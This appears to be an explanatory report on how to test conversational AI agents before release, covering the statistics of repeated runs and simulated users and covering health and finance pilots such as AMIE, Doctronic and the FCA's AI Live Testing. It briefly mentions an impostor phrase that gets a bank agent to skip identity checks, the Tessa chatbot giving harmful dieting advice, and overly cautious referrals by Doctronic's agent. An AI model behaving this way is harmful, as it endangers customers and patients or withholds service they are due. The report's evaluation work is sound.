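Repeated runs are still the only way to find out whether an agent handles the same request reliably. τ-bench introduced a measure for this, pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, then

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43.

If eight customers ask the bank for the same fee refund, the chance that the agent gets all eight right is less than even.

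This shortcut works for a single task but can mislead when the 90% is an average over many. One agent might succeed 90% of the time on every task, which gives a pass^8 of 43%. Another might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, which gives 90%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, therefore calculate pass^k for each task first and then take the average. For a task with c successes in n runs, the estimate is

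C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. It is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. The bank would much rather have the second agent, because it can send the tenth kind of request to staff, whereas the first agent can fail anywhere.

Current models are not yet reliable on business tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of ThinkingBox's 507 tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and passed all 20 on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of runs but passed all 20 on only 17.6% of tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of them, so most of its successes must come from tasks it almost always gets right. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that 24 passed at least once but only 12 passed every time.

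Repeated runs can also expose regressions that an average hides. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model before and after extra training. On ThinkingBox's tasks for a bank's internal IT desk, the model's average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, yet the rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls will be due to chance, but a company that saw only the average wouldn't know to check them.

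### Errors that more tests won't fix

Chance makes a test score too high or too low, and this error shrinks as the number of independent tests grows. More tests do not reduce bias, which is the gap between what the test measures on average and what the company wants to know.

Suppose the bank's agent resolves 77% of requests from simulated customers but would resolve only 64% from real ones, a gap close to the largest that Zhou and colleagues measured on τ-bench. With 500 independent simulated tests, the bank's 95% interval would run from about 73% to 81%. With 50,000, it would narrow to 76.6% to 77.4%, but its center would still be 13 points above the real rate.

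The rule of three has the same weakness. Thirty thousand simulated conversations without a failure put an upper limit on how often the agent fails with simulated customers. If none of those customers is a husband who knows the answers to his wife's security questions, the bank has no evidence about how the agent handles that case. Milletarì and Kundu point out more generally that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. Using real conversations doesn't remove bias either. Williams and colleagues had more than a million, and still suspect a "fixed bias term" in their forecasts.

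Using several models as the simulated customer has limited benefit because the models tend to be wrong in the same direction. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, asked six models to answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries would, and compared the results with real surveys. The models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and averaging their answers can't remove a shared error. Zerhoudi then used the human data from seven countries to measure the bias on each question, and subtracted that bias in the other five, which cut the average error there from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Answering a survey is different from asking a bank for a refund, but the same method applies to simulated customers.

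### Correcting a large simulated sample with a small human one

The bank could run the agent on 5,000 different simulated tasks, pick 200 of them at random, and have people play the customer in those. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine the two sets of results. The cheap measurements supply a first estimate, and the paired ones show how far off it is:

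corrected rate = simulated rate on all tasks − average of (simulated result − human result) on the paired tasks.

If the agent succeeds with 77% of simulated customers, and its success rate with people is 13 points lower on the paired tasks, the corrected rate is 77 − 13 = 64%. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(σ_d²/n + σ_s²/N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the paired differences, n is the number of pairs, σ_s is the standard deviation of the simulated results and N is the number of simulated tasks. Each difference is 1 if only the simulated conversation succeeded, −1 if only the human one did, and 0 if they ended the same way. With σ_d = 0.6, the margin is

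1.96 × √(0.36/200 + 0.18/5,000) ≈ 0.08,

so the bank can say that its agent would resolve 64% of requests, plus or minus about 8 points. Almost all of that margin comes from the 200 pairs. Another 50,000 simulated tasks would barely change it.

The correction removes the bias, but in this example it doesn't reduce the amount of human testing the bank needs. The 200 human results alone would have given 64% plus or minus about 7 points, a slightly smaller margin. A standard deviation of 0.6 implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between simulated and human results on the same task, so a simulated customer's success is a very weak predictor of a person's. At these success rates, the correlation has to exceed about 0.44 before the simulated results narrow the margin. In the best possible case, where people fail every task that simulated customers fail plus another 13% of tasks, the margin would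 be under 5 points.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids this loss of precision by multiplying the simulated results by a tunable weight. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, and a well-chosen weight makes it no less precise than the human results alone. For the bank, the best weight would be about 0.13, so the simulated results would count for little. A weight that low shows that the simulator is a poor guide to which tasks people will have trouble with.

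In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) set out the conditions for the correction to work. The paired tasks must come from the same population as the rest, so the bank can't choose the 200 that are easiest to explain to participants. It also can't use the same 200 conversations both to improve the simulator and to measure its error. Song and colleagues call this double-dipping and show that it produces intervals that are too narrow. The people playing customers must also get the same results as real customers would, which no formula can check.

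The method is much less useful for rare failures. If none of the 200 people manages to obtain someone else's account details, the human evidence puts an upper limit of 1.5% on the rate of that failure, or 1,500 conversations a month. The simulated tests can suggest a lower figure, but only if the bank assumes that simulated customers would have exposed the same faults as real ones.

### When the team has already seen the tests

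Reusing the same tests after fixing the failures they found can also spoil a release test. Suppose the bank's first run of 500 independent tests had turned up three disclosures, giving an estimated rate of 0.6% and an upper bound of about 1.6%. Engineers fix the three faults, rerun the same tests and get no disclosures. They have shown that the known faults are gone, but they can't apply the rule of three and announce a rate below 0.6%. If each fix covers only the case that prompted it, the rate in all other conversations hasn't changed.

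Picking the version with the best score also inflates the result, even if nobody studies the failures. If twenty versions all had a true success rate of 80% and each was tested on 200 tasks, chance would typically move each score by about three points. The best of the twenty would score about 85% if the errors were independent. Versions tested on the same tasks will have similar errors, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the best score would still tend to be too high.

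The usual remedy is to keep a separate set of tests that the engineers never see and use it only for the release decision. The set becomes less useful with each failed attempt, because the team learns something about what is in it. Drawing a new set for each attempt is better, but the bank still has to count the attempts. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.6% has a 5% chance of passing 500 fresh tests without a failure. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 40%.

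The pass mark needs the same protection as the tests. *AI agent release criteria*, a guide from Rasa, which makes software for building agents, says a team that changes a threshold after a failure should record the change as a new product decision.

### Testing dangerous conversations more often

Thirty thousand random conversations are an inefficient way to look for disclosures, because most customers are asking about their own accounts. Suppose that in 1% of conversations, or 1,000 a month, the caller is trying to get into someone else's account. A random sample of 30,000 would contain about 300 of these. The bank could instead test 3,000 of them and 3,000 ordinary ones, and then weight each group by its share of real traffic:

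overall rate = 0.01 × (rate in risky conversations) + 0.99 × (rate in ordinary ones).

If the agent fails in 30 of the risky tests and none of the ordinary ones, its raw failure rate is 0.5%, which would mean 500 disclosures a month. The weighted estimate is 0.01%, or ten a month. Engineers also have 30 failures to study.

The bank still has to test ordinary conversations. By the rule of three, 3,000 of them without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%, which could add another 99 disclosures a month. The agent might, for example, open the wrong account when two customers have similar names. The estimate of ten a month also depends on the share of impostors in the traffic, and it doubles if that share is 2% instead of 1%.

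Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for the rarest failures. They point out that a one-in-ten-million-conversations catastrophe is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. At the bank, such a catastrophe would happen about once in eight years. They add that even weighted sampling will miss a new danger if the old conversations don't lead the new model into it.

Creating the risky cases can also introduce bias. Companies often steer simulated customers with labels taken from finished conversations, such as "customer became angry". *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training a simulator on such labels biases it, because the labels partly reflect what the old agent did. A customer who was angry because the old agent lost a refund has no reason to be angry with a new agent that finds it. The bank would do better to specify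 what the caller knows and wants at the start, and let the caller's mood develop during the conversation.

### What rate the bank could accept

None of this arithmetic tells the bank which rate to aim for. Rasa gives the example of an invented travel assistant that completes 45 of 50 tasks. Two of the failures are timeouts, two are answers that cite the wrong policy, and in one the assistant never established who the customer was. Rasa suggests that the timeouts might be tolerable in a limited pilot with a working fallback, while the identity failure should block the affected action. The bank could set a limit for each kind of failure in the same way. These figures are only illustrations:

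| Failure | Harm to the customer | Limit | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless transfer to staff | A wait | 1 in 20 | 60 |
| Wrong fee quoted | A second call to put it right | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Refund to the wrong account | Days without the money | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Details given to the wrong person | Possible fraud, and no way to take them back | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The limits should also depend on the service that the agent replaces. If the bank's staff give details to the wrong person in 1 of every 5,000 conversations, they do it 20 times a month. An agent that does it ten times a month would be an improvement, and waiting until it was perfect would leave customers with the worse service. If the staff rate is 1 in 50,000, the same agent would cause five times as many disclosures as the staff. The bank may well not know which rate is correct, because checking 500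 staff calls and finding no disclosures gives the same 0.6% bound as 500 tests of the agent with no failures.

Comparing error rates leaves out the money that a customer with a stolen card may lose while waiting 40 minutes for a person. It also leaves out how quickly one weakness in the agent can be exploited. Staff mistakes are spread across many people and days, but every copy of the agent has the same weaknesses, so an impostor who finds a phrase that gets the agent to skip the identity check can use that phrase a hundred times in one night. A monthly limit of ten disclosures does little to prevent this unless the bank can also detect the pattern and shut off account lookups within minutes.

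## What evidence health services and medical developers have used to go live

A clinic can't collect 30,000 supervised conversations before it treats its first patient with a new system. Health services and developers that have published their evidence usually started with a few hundred cases or fewer. They limited the risk to patients by having a clinician catch mistakes, and they recorded the clinician's corrections as data. Their results therefore mostly show how the system performs with a clinician, which is a problem when the next step is to remove the clinician.

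Who receives the system's advice also matters. A clinician has examined the patient and can overrule the system, but patients who use an agent directly may not notice a wrong answer or may overlook a right one, as Bean and colleagues found in their study of medical scenarios.

### From patient actors to 100 patients in Boston

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google chat system that asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. The early evidence for it came from simulated consultations in which trained actors played the patients. AMIE did about as well as primary care doctors, and in some respects better. Its developers also used patients played by AI to adjust its instructions.

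In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then tested it on 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston hospital's clinic. The hospital's research committee approved the plan. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment until staff had read every transcript. A doctor watched each chat through a shared screen and could interrupt if the patient seemed to be in danger, became very distressed by the chat, might come to clinical harm or asked to stop. The same doctor then talked to the patient and corrected any errors. The patient's own clinician received the transcript before the appointment, which took place up to five days after the chat.

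No supervising doctor had to stop a chat. Doctors added something in three cases, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct a date. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. Doctors who didn't know which plan came from AMIE found no significant difference in safety between its treatment plans and the clinicians', but they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective.

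By the rule of three, 100 chats without a stop are still consistent with a stop being necessary in up to 3% of chats. That figure treats AMIE as one system, but after 50 patients the team replaced its underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. Although the team expected little loss of quality, the 50 chats with each model, taken separately, are consistent with a rate of up to 6%.

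Triage staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were known to be pregnant, had mental health complaints or had no computer. These precautions were sensible for a first study, but they mean it provides little evidence about the people for whom a wrong answer could be most dangerous. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved care.

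The AMIE study revealed problems that actors, whose complaints always match the script, had little chance of exposing. Two patients wanted to discuss something other than the complaint in their records, in one case a pregnancy and in the other a mental health problem, and the researchers had to exclude them partway through. Some older patients typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, the clinician reported not having had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. Brodeur and colleagues present the study as a step towards clinical use and call for further research, and 100 supervised chats can't support much more than that.

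### A warning tool for clinicians in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of likely mistakes. Patients never talk to it, so it isn't a conversational agent in the sense used here. But Penda tested it in several ways, and each revealed something the previous one had missed. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. OpenAI funded the study, supplied the model and took part in the analysis.

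Penda began with an audit of 100 randomly chosen cases after introducing the first version of its tool in February 2024. Its quality team scored the tool's advice from 1 (harmful) to 5 (outstanding). One case had too little documentation to score. Among the other 99 cases, the advice got a 5 in 64, a 4 in 21 and a 3 in 14. The audit helped convince Penda's leaders to develop the tool further, although finding no harmful advice in 99 cases doesn't rule out a true rate of 3%. The team also found that clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice.

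Penda rebuilt the tool to run automatically. A green mark means no concerns, a yellow one is a warning the clinician can open, and a red one is a pop-up the clinician must acknowledge. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, where it logged its warnings without showing them.

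This design let Penda measure what clinicians did with a warning, which shadow running alone can't show. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who saw the warnings were fixing few more problems than those who didn't. Penda then coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with unresolved warnings fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

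Staff who watched clinicians at work found another fault that testing before the rollout had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its warnings arrived too late to be useful. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell below three seconds.

To measure the effect on care, 108 doctors from outside Penda rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found fewer errors in all four areas:

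| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

These results come from March and April. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been due to chance. A company that stopped after a one-month pilot might have concluded that the tool did not reduce treatment errors.

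The evidence for fewer errors is good but has weaknesses. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (Fleiss' kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). The raters also saw only the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement in history-taking may be better record-keeping. Ratings of the visits by GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, so a team that relied on a model to grade the visits would have reported a much larger benefit than the doctors found.

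The evidence that the tool helped patients get better is less clear. Eight days after their visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients for follow-up. Penda's review of safety reports found no case in which the tool's advice directly caused harm. Korom and colleagues estimate that giving the tool to all of Penda's clinicians would prevent about 29,000 treatment errors a year.

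### Doctors approving each renewal in Utah

Utah let an agent that speaks to patients go live with much less evidence about its actual task, which is renewing prescriptions for long-term conditions. The agent was built by the company Doctronic. The patient proves their identity, photographs the label of their current medicine, and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. The agent checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription, then either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

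The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes Doctronic's application. The application's main evidence was a comparison of Doctronic's AI with clinicians in 500 remote urgent-care consultations. The AI's first choice of diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

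That study tested whether the AI could diagnose people who had just fallen ill. Renewing a prescription is a different task, because the agent has to notice when a drug that has suited a patient for years no longer does. Mistakes could be serious, since the 192 drugs on the original list included the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

The state's AI office, which can temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test AI, made the decision with the state's licensing division. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that several medical professionals reviewed the plan before launch and suggested many changes. To make up for the missing evidence, the agreement set out three phases:

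1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
3. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what the company must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the agent, but sets no pass mark for moving to the next.

The pilot started in January 2026. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension and complaining that the state hadn't consulted the board. State officials refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, supported the board and objected that human review would later become occasional. The officials' answer was reasonable for the first phase, but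 it didn't explain what would justify the third phase.

Results from the first five months appeared in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

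The 97% figure is limited evidence because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had not approved, so the second review could raise the figure but not lower it. A second doctor would probably have questioned some of the approvals too. All the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

The reviewers also judged each renewal using the information the agent had gathered. If a patient's kidneys have started to fail, but the patient doesn't mention it and the agent doesn't ask, the doctor will see what looks like a complete history and approve the renewal. A high rate of agreement can't rule out this mistake, because the agent and the doctor are missing the same fact. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, and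 the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, lists stronger record requirements among the changes to the pilot. The state also removed one drug from the agent's list.

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's public status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. In the analyses that Doctronic gave the office, no disagreement between the agent and the doctors carried more than a minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to make the agent misbehave had found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that typical users were unlikely to be harmed. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet. The absence of incidents reveals little about how the agent would perform alone, because a doctor had approved every renewal.

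Even after 250 sound recommendations in a row, as many as one in 83 patients could still receive an unsafe one. The second phase could lower that upper limit considerably if doctors review all 1,000 patients' renewals. But Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample only 10% of cases in that phase, which would be a much weaker test than the agreement describes.

Sampling in the third phase would be slow to detect a rare fault. If the agent handled 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 was dangerous, it would issue two dangerous renewals a month. A 5% sample would include one about every ten months.

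Doctronic may also change the agent between phases. Doctors considered 31% of the agent's clinical referrals overly cautious, and one of the company's founders says it can tune the system to approve more. That might help patients waiting for medicine, but the newly approved cases would be ones the earlier version referred to doctors. Doctronic would need a new round of reviews before prescriptions are issued, concentrated on those cases.

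Seven months after it began, the pilot was still in its first phase. In October 2026, Utah expanded the wider programme. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, describes pilots ranging from prescription renewals to acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, names three more companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that two large health systems have signed on. The expanded programme's use of outside evaluators addresses one of the main weaknesses of the early Doctronic results, that the company's own doctors graded its agent.

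### When the clinician steps in

Other developers have put the human check at different points. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health whose every reply a physician must rate within 15 minutes, and Therabot, a therapy chatbot whose replies staff monitored during its trial. The timing determines which harms the check can prevent:

| When a person checks | Example | What can still go wrong |
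|---|---|---|
| Before the decision takes effect | Doctronic, phase one | The reviewer lacks the same fact as the agent |
| During the conversation | AMIE | The supervisor misses a mistake or interrupts too late |
| Within minutes | Mo | The patient acts on the reply first |
| After the renewal, for every patient | Doctronic, phase two | The patient has already taken the medicine |
| After the renewal, for a sample | Doctronic, phase three | Nobody looks at most of the mistakes |

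Hippocratic AI supervises its agents and limits them to low-risk tasks that don't involve diagnosis. The agents can also hand a patient over to a nurse. Babylon Health's older symptom checker, which was not based on a language model, worked without supervision and raised concerns about wrong diagnoses.

Therabot also went through a randomised trial, which gives better evidence of benefit than an agreement rate can. In 2025, Heinz and colleagues assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to either four weeks with the chatbot or a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the group that used it. This is good evidence that access to Therabot was better than waiting, but it doesn't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist, or that it would be equally safe if staff stopped reading its replies and contacting participants when something went wrong.

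### Tessa, a chatbot withdrawn after a successful trial

A randomised trial is also evidence only about the version that people used in it. The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa that taught people at risk of an eating disorder to think differently about their bodies. In 2022, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues reported a randomised trial with about 700 women, in which those who used the chatbot became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list. Few of the systems described here had such strong evidence.

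The chatbot in the trial gave replies that people had written in advance. The company that ran Tessa later added generative AI, which could write new ones. In May 2023, users reported that Tessa was recommending calorie deficits and regular weighing, which can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity then took it offline.

The trial's results were valid for the scripted chatbot, but nobody could use them to predict what the new version would write, because the old version couldn't have given that advice. A much smaller test of the new version, with people asking how to lose weight, might have exposed the problem before release.

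### What regulators ask for before first use

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The law exempts some software for health professionals if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves, but it doesn't exempt software that advises patients. A warning tool like AI Consult might therefore qualify, but the exemption would not cover what a system like AMIE tells patients.

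The FDA is still developing its approach to generative AI that speaks to patients. When one of its advisory committees discussed mental health chatbots in November 2025, the agency had not yet authorised any generative AI device for mental health. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements for Doctronic and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against the company as long as it keeps to the contract. The contract's three phases are especially important because the agent didn't first have to pass a federal device review.

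In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also considers the developer's intended purpose. A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside the device rules, but a company that adapts the same model to diagnose or treat patients is probably making a medical device. The MHRA works through difficult cases with developers in its AI Airlock scheme, and in 2025 it set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare.

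The National Health Service (NHS) in England has its own safety standards for health software, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts the software into use. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing risk. Each must also keep a hazard log, which records how the software could harm a patient, how likely and severe the harm would be, and what reduces the risk. Each then uses this log and the supporting evidence to argue, in a clinical safety case, that the software is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

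The two standards separate responsibilities that a single test score can blur. A manufacturer can show that its agent asks about kidney disease, but only the clinic can show that someone will be there when the agent refers a patient to a doctor. If an NHS practice wanted to use a renewal agent like Doctronic's, part of its hazard log might look like this:

| Hazard | Possible cause | Control | Evidence that the control works |
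|---|---|---|---|
| The agent renews a drug that a doctor has stopped | The patient photographs an old label | Check the patient's record first | Tests with outdated labels, then shadow running on live records |
| The agent misses a warning symptom | The patient doesn't mention it | Required questions for each drug | Chats with real patients, compared with their full records |
| A doctor approves an unsafe renewal | Hundreds of safe ones came before it | Limits on each doctor's workload | The share of deliberately planted errors that doctors catch |
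| A referral goes unanswered | Nobody is on duty | A staffed queue with a time limit | A trial run at night and at weekends |

Simulated patients could supply much of the evidence for the first row but very little for the last two. Neither standard sets a number of test conversations or requires a randomised trial, so a safety case can rest on weak evidence if the safety officer accepts it. But the officer has to sign an argument about each hazard, which makes it harder to rely on one average score.

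The manufacturer also has to review the safety case when it changes the software. Under such a rule, Tessa's operator would have had to explain why a trial of prewritten replies was evidence about replies written by a language model.

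## What evidence banks, insurers and public bodies have used to go live

A bank in the UK doesn't need a regulator's permission to open a chatbot to its customers. It has to follow the same rules as in the rest of its business and decide for itself how much evidence is enough. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, has promised not to write separate rules for AI. In April 2025 it offered, in its *Proposal for AI Live Testing*, to help firms work out what evidence they need. The proposal cites a survey in which 75% of 118 firms already used AI, though mostly for internal work.

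Responses to the proposal help explain why so little of this AI reached customers. The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses, 15 of them from regulated firms. Many firms described products that did well in a trial version but never went live. They found it hard to say whether 90% accuracy was enough or 95% was needed, and whether an AI system should match staff or clearly beat them. Some respondents said senior managers feared personal repercussions if they approved a system that failed. One firm said people expected AI to be nearly perfect, even at tasks where staff make mistakes. Respondents also warned that a system can behave very differently in live use than in validation.

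### AI Live Testing

To join the scheme, a firm needs a well-developed product that it plans to release within months. According to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*, it must also have identified the product's risks and be able to show how it would test for them with real customers. The original proposal required "effective pre-deployment testing", but the revised terms ask only for "some". A firm can therefore enter with fairly weak synthetic evidence, although the FCA and its technical partner Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, then examine that evidence. The scheme has three phases:

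1. In the discovery phase, the firm, the FCA and Advai discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
2. In framework validation, they assess whether the firm's tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks.
3. In the testing phase, the firm runs the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the FCA evaluate the findings together.

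The firm supervises the agent day to day. The FCA may ask for monitoring data, and it can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time. Unlike the first phase of Utah's prescription pilot, the terms don't require a person to check every reply. The FCA can give a firm individual guidance or waive a rule. But it says the scheme is not an audit or a certification, so a bank can't present its participation as proof that its agent is safe.

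Each group of firms tests for about six months. If a bank gave its agent 1% of 100,000 monthly conversations for that long, the agent would handle 6,000. If it never gave account details to the wrong person, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the rate of such disclosures. That bound is useful evidence, but it is five times the limit of 1 in 10,000 suggested earlier for the hypothetical bank, and it assumes the monitoring would catch every disclosure.

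The first group had seven firms, including NatWest, Monzo, Santander and the home insurer Homeprotect. The FCA reported that some of them worked on helping customers with spending and saving decisions. In April 2026 the FCA (2026) named eight more, including Barclays, UBS, Experian and Lloyds Banking Group (through its pensions business, Scottish Widows). Their projects include payments made by AI agents, explanations of credit scores and checks for money laundering, so only some of the results will be about conversational agents. Testing ends this year, and the FCA plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. The results may be better than an average firm would get, because the FCA chose applicants with mature products.

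### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

Early in 2026, a parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance on AI by the end of the year. On 19 October, the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices that draws partly on AI Live Testing. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the collection's three subjects are the treatment of customers (especially vulnerable ones), governance, and keeping services running when something fails.

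The FCA's examples on testing are about comparing results across customer groups, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). They introduce no new requirements, so they don't answer the firms' question about 90% or 95%. The FCA also says that firms remain responsible for AI they buy from suppliers.

Comparing groups is good advice, but it takes more test conversations than a firm might expect. Suppose an agent succeeds with 73% of vulnerable customers, who make up 5% of the total, and 93% of everyone else. Its overall success rate would be 92%, which hides the gap. A random sample of 500 conversations would include only about 25 with vulnerable customers, giving a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for that group. To reduce it to five points, the firm would need about 300 conversations with vulnerable customers, so it would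 have to recruit them deliberately.

Lawyers disagree about how much the examples help. In Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026), Rundle argues that they do little to clarify what the FCA expects. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that other lawyers expect enforcement too, after the FCA found failings at more than 200 firms. On 24 November the FCA added a page, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for AI agents and also addresses technology providers and social media platforms.

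### What model risk rules ask for

Regulators have long told banks how to check the statistical models they use to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. The usual approach has three parts that would suit a conversational agent well.

Independent validation means that people who didn't build the model and don't benefit from its release try to find its faults. Manual QA by the team that built an agent wouldn't count. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If a credit model predicts that 3% of borrowers will default and 5% do, the bank has to find out why. For an agent, the bank would compare the simulated success rate with the live one, much as OpenAI does after deployment simulation. Accountability means that an identifiable person answers for the decision to use the model.

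In its 2023 statement SS1/23, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, says it expects independent validation and a senior manager who is accountable for the bank's whole approach to model risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the statement predates the widespread use of generative AI and doesn't explicitly address all of its risks. An FCA-commissioned review of AI in retail finance led to no change in the broader regime that makes senior managers personally accountable, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*.

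The United States has moved in the other direction. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced guidance in place since 2011 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance still calls for validation, monitoring and independent challenge, according to RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. But American Banker reports that it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Even for the models it covers, "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to a statement quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026).

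An American bank that releases a refund agent therefore has no model risk guidance written for such agents. Laws still apply, including those against misleading customers, and the bank can follow the same three steps voluntarily. According to the consultancy Protiviti, the regulators have promised to ask for public comments on AI models, which could lead to guidance on agents.

Singapore has chosen to include AI agents in its guidelines on AI risk management. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) proposed the guidelines in November 2025, and Fintech News Singapore reported that they would cover agents. The proposal dealt with oversight by boards and senior managers, risk management, and controls from development through use. MAS issued the final version on 7 October 2026, according to *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, an entry in the regulatory tracker Digital Policy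 Alert. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027. The life-cycle controls, which matter most for testing, take effect in October 2028.

### EU rules on testing with real people

Article 60 of the EU's AI Act sets conditions for testing high-risk systems on real people outside a regulator's own test scheme. The Act's high-risk category includes systems used to assess creditworthiness, price life or health insurance, or decide who qualifies for public benefits. The developer must send a test plan to the national authority and get its approval, which the developer can generally assume if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can leave at any time, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

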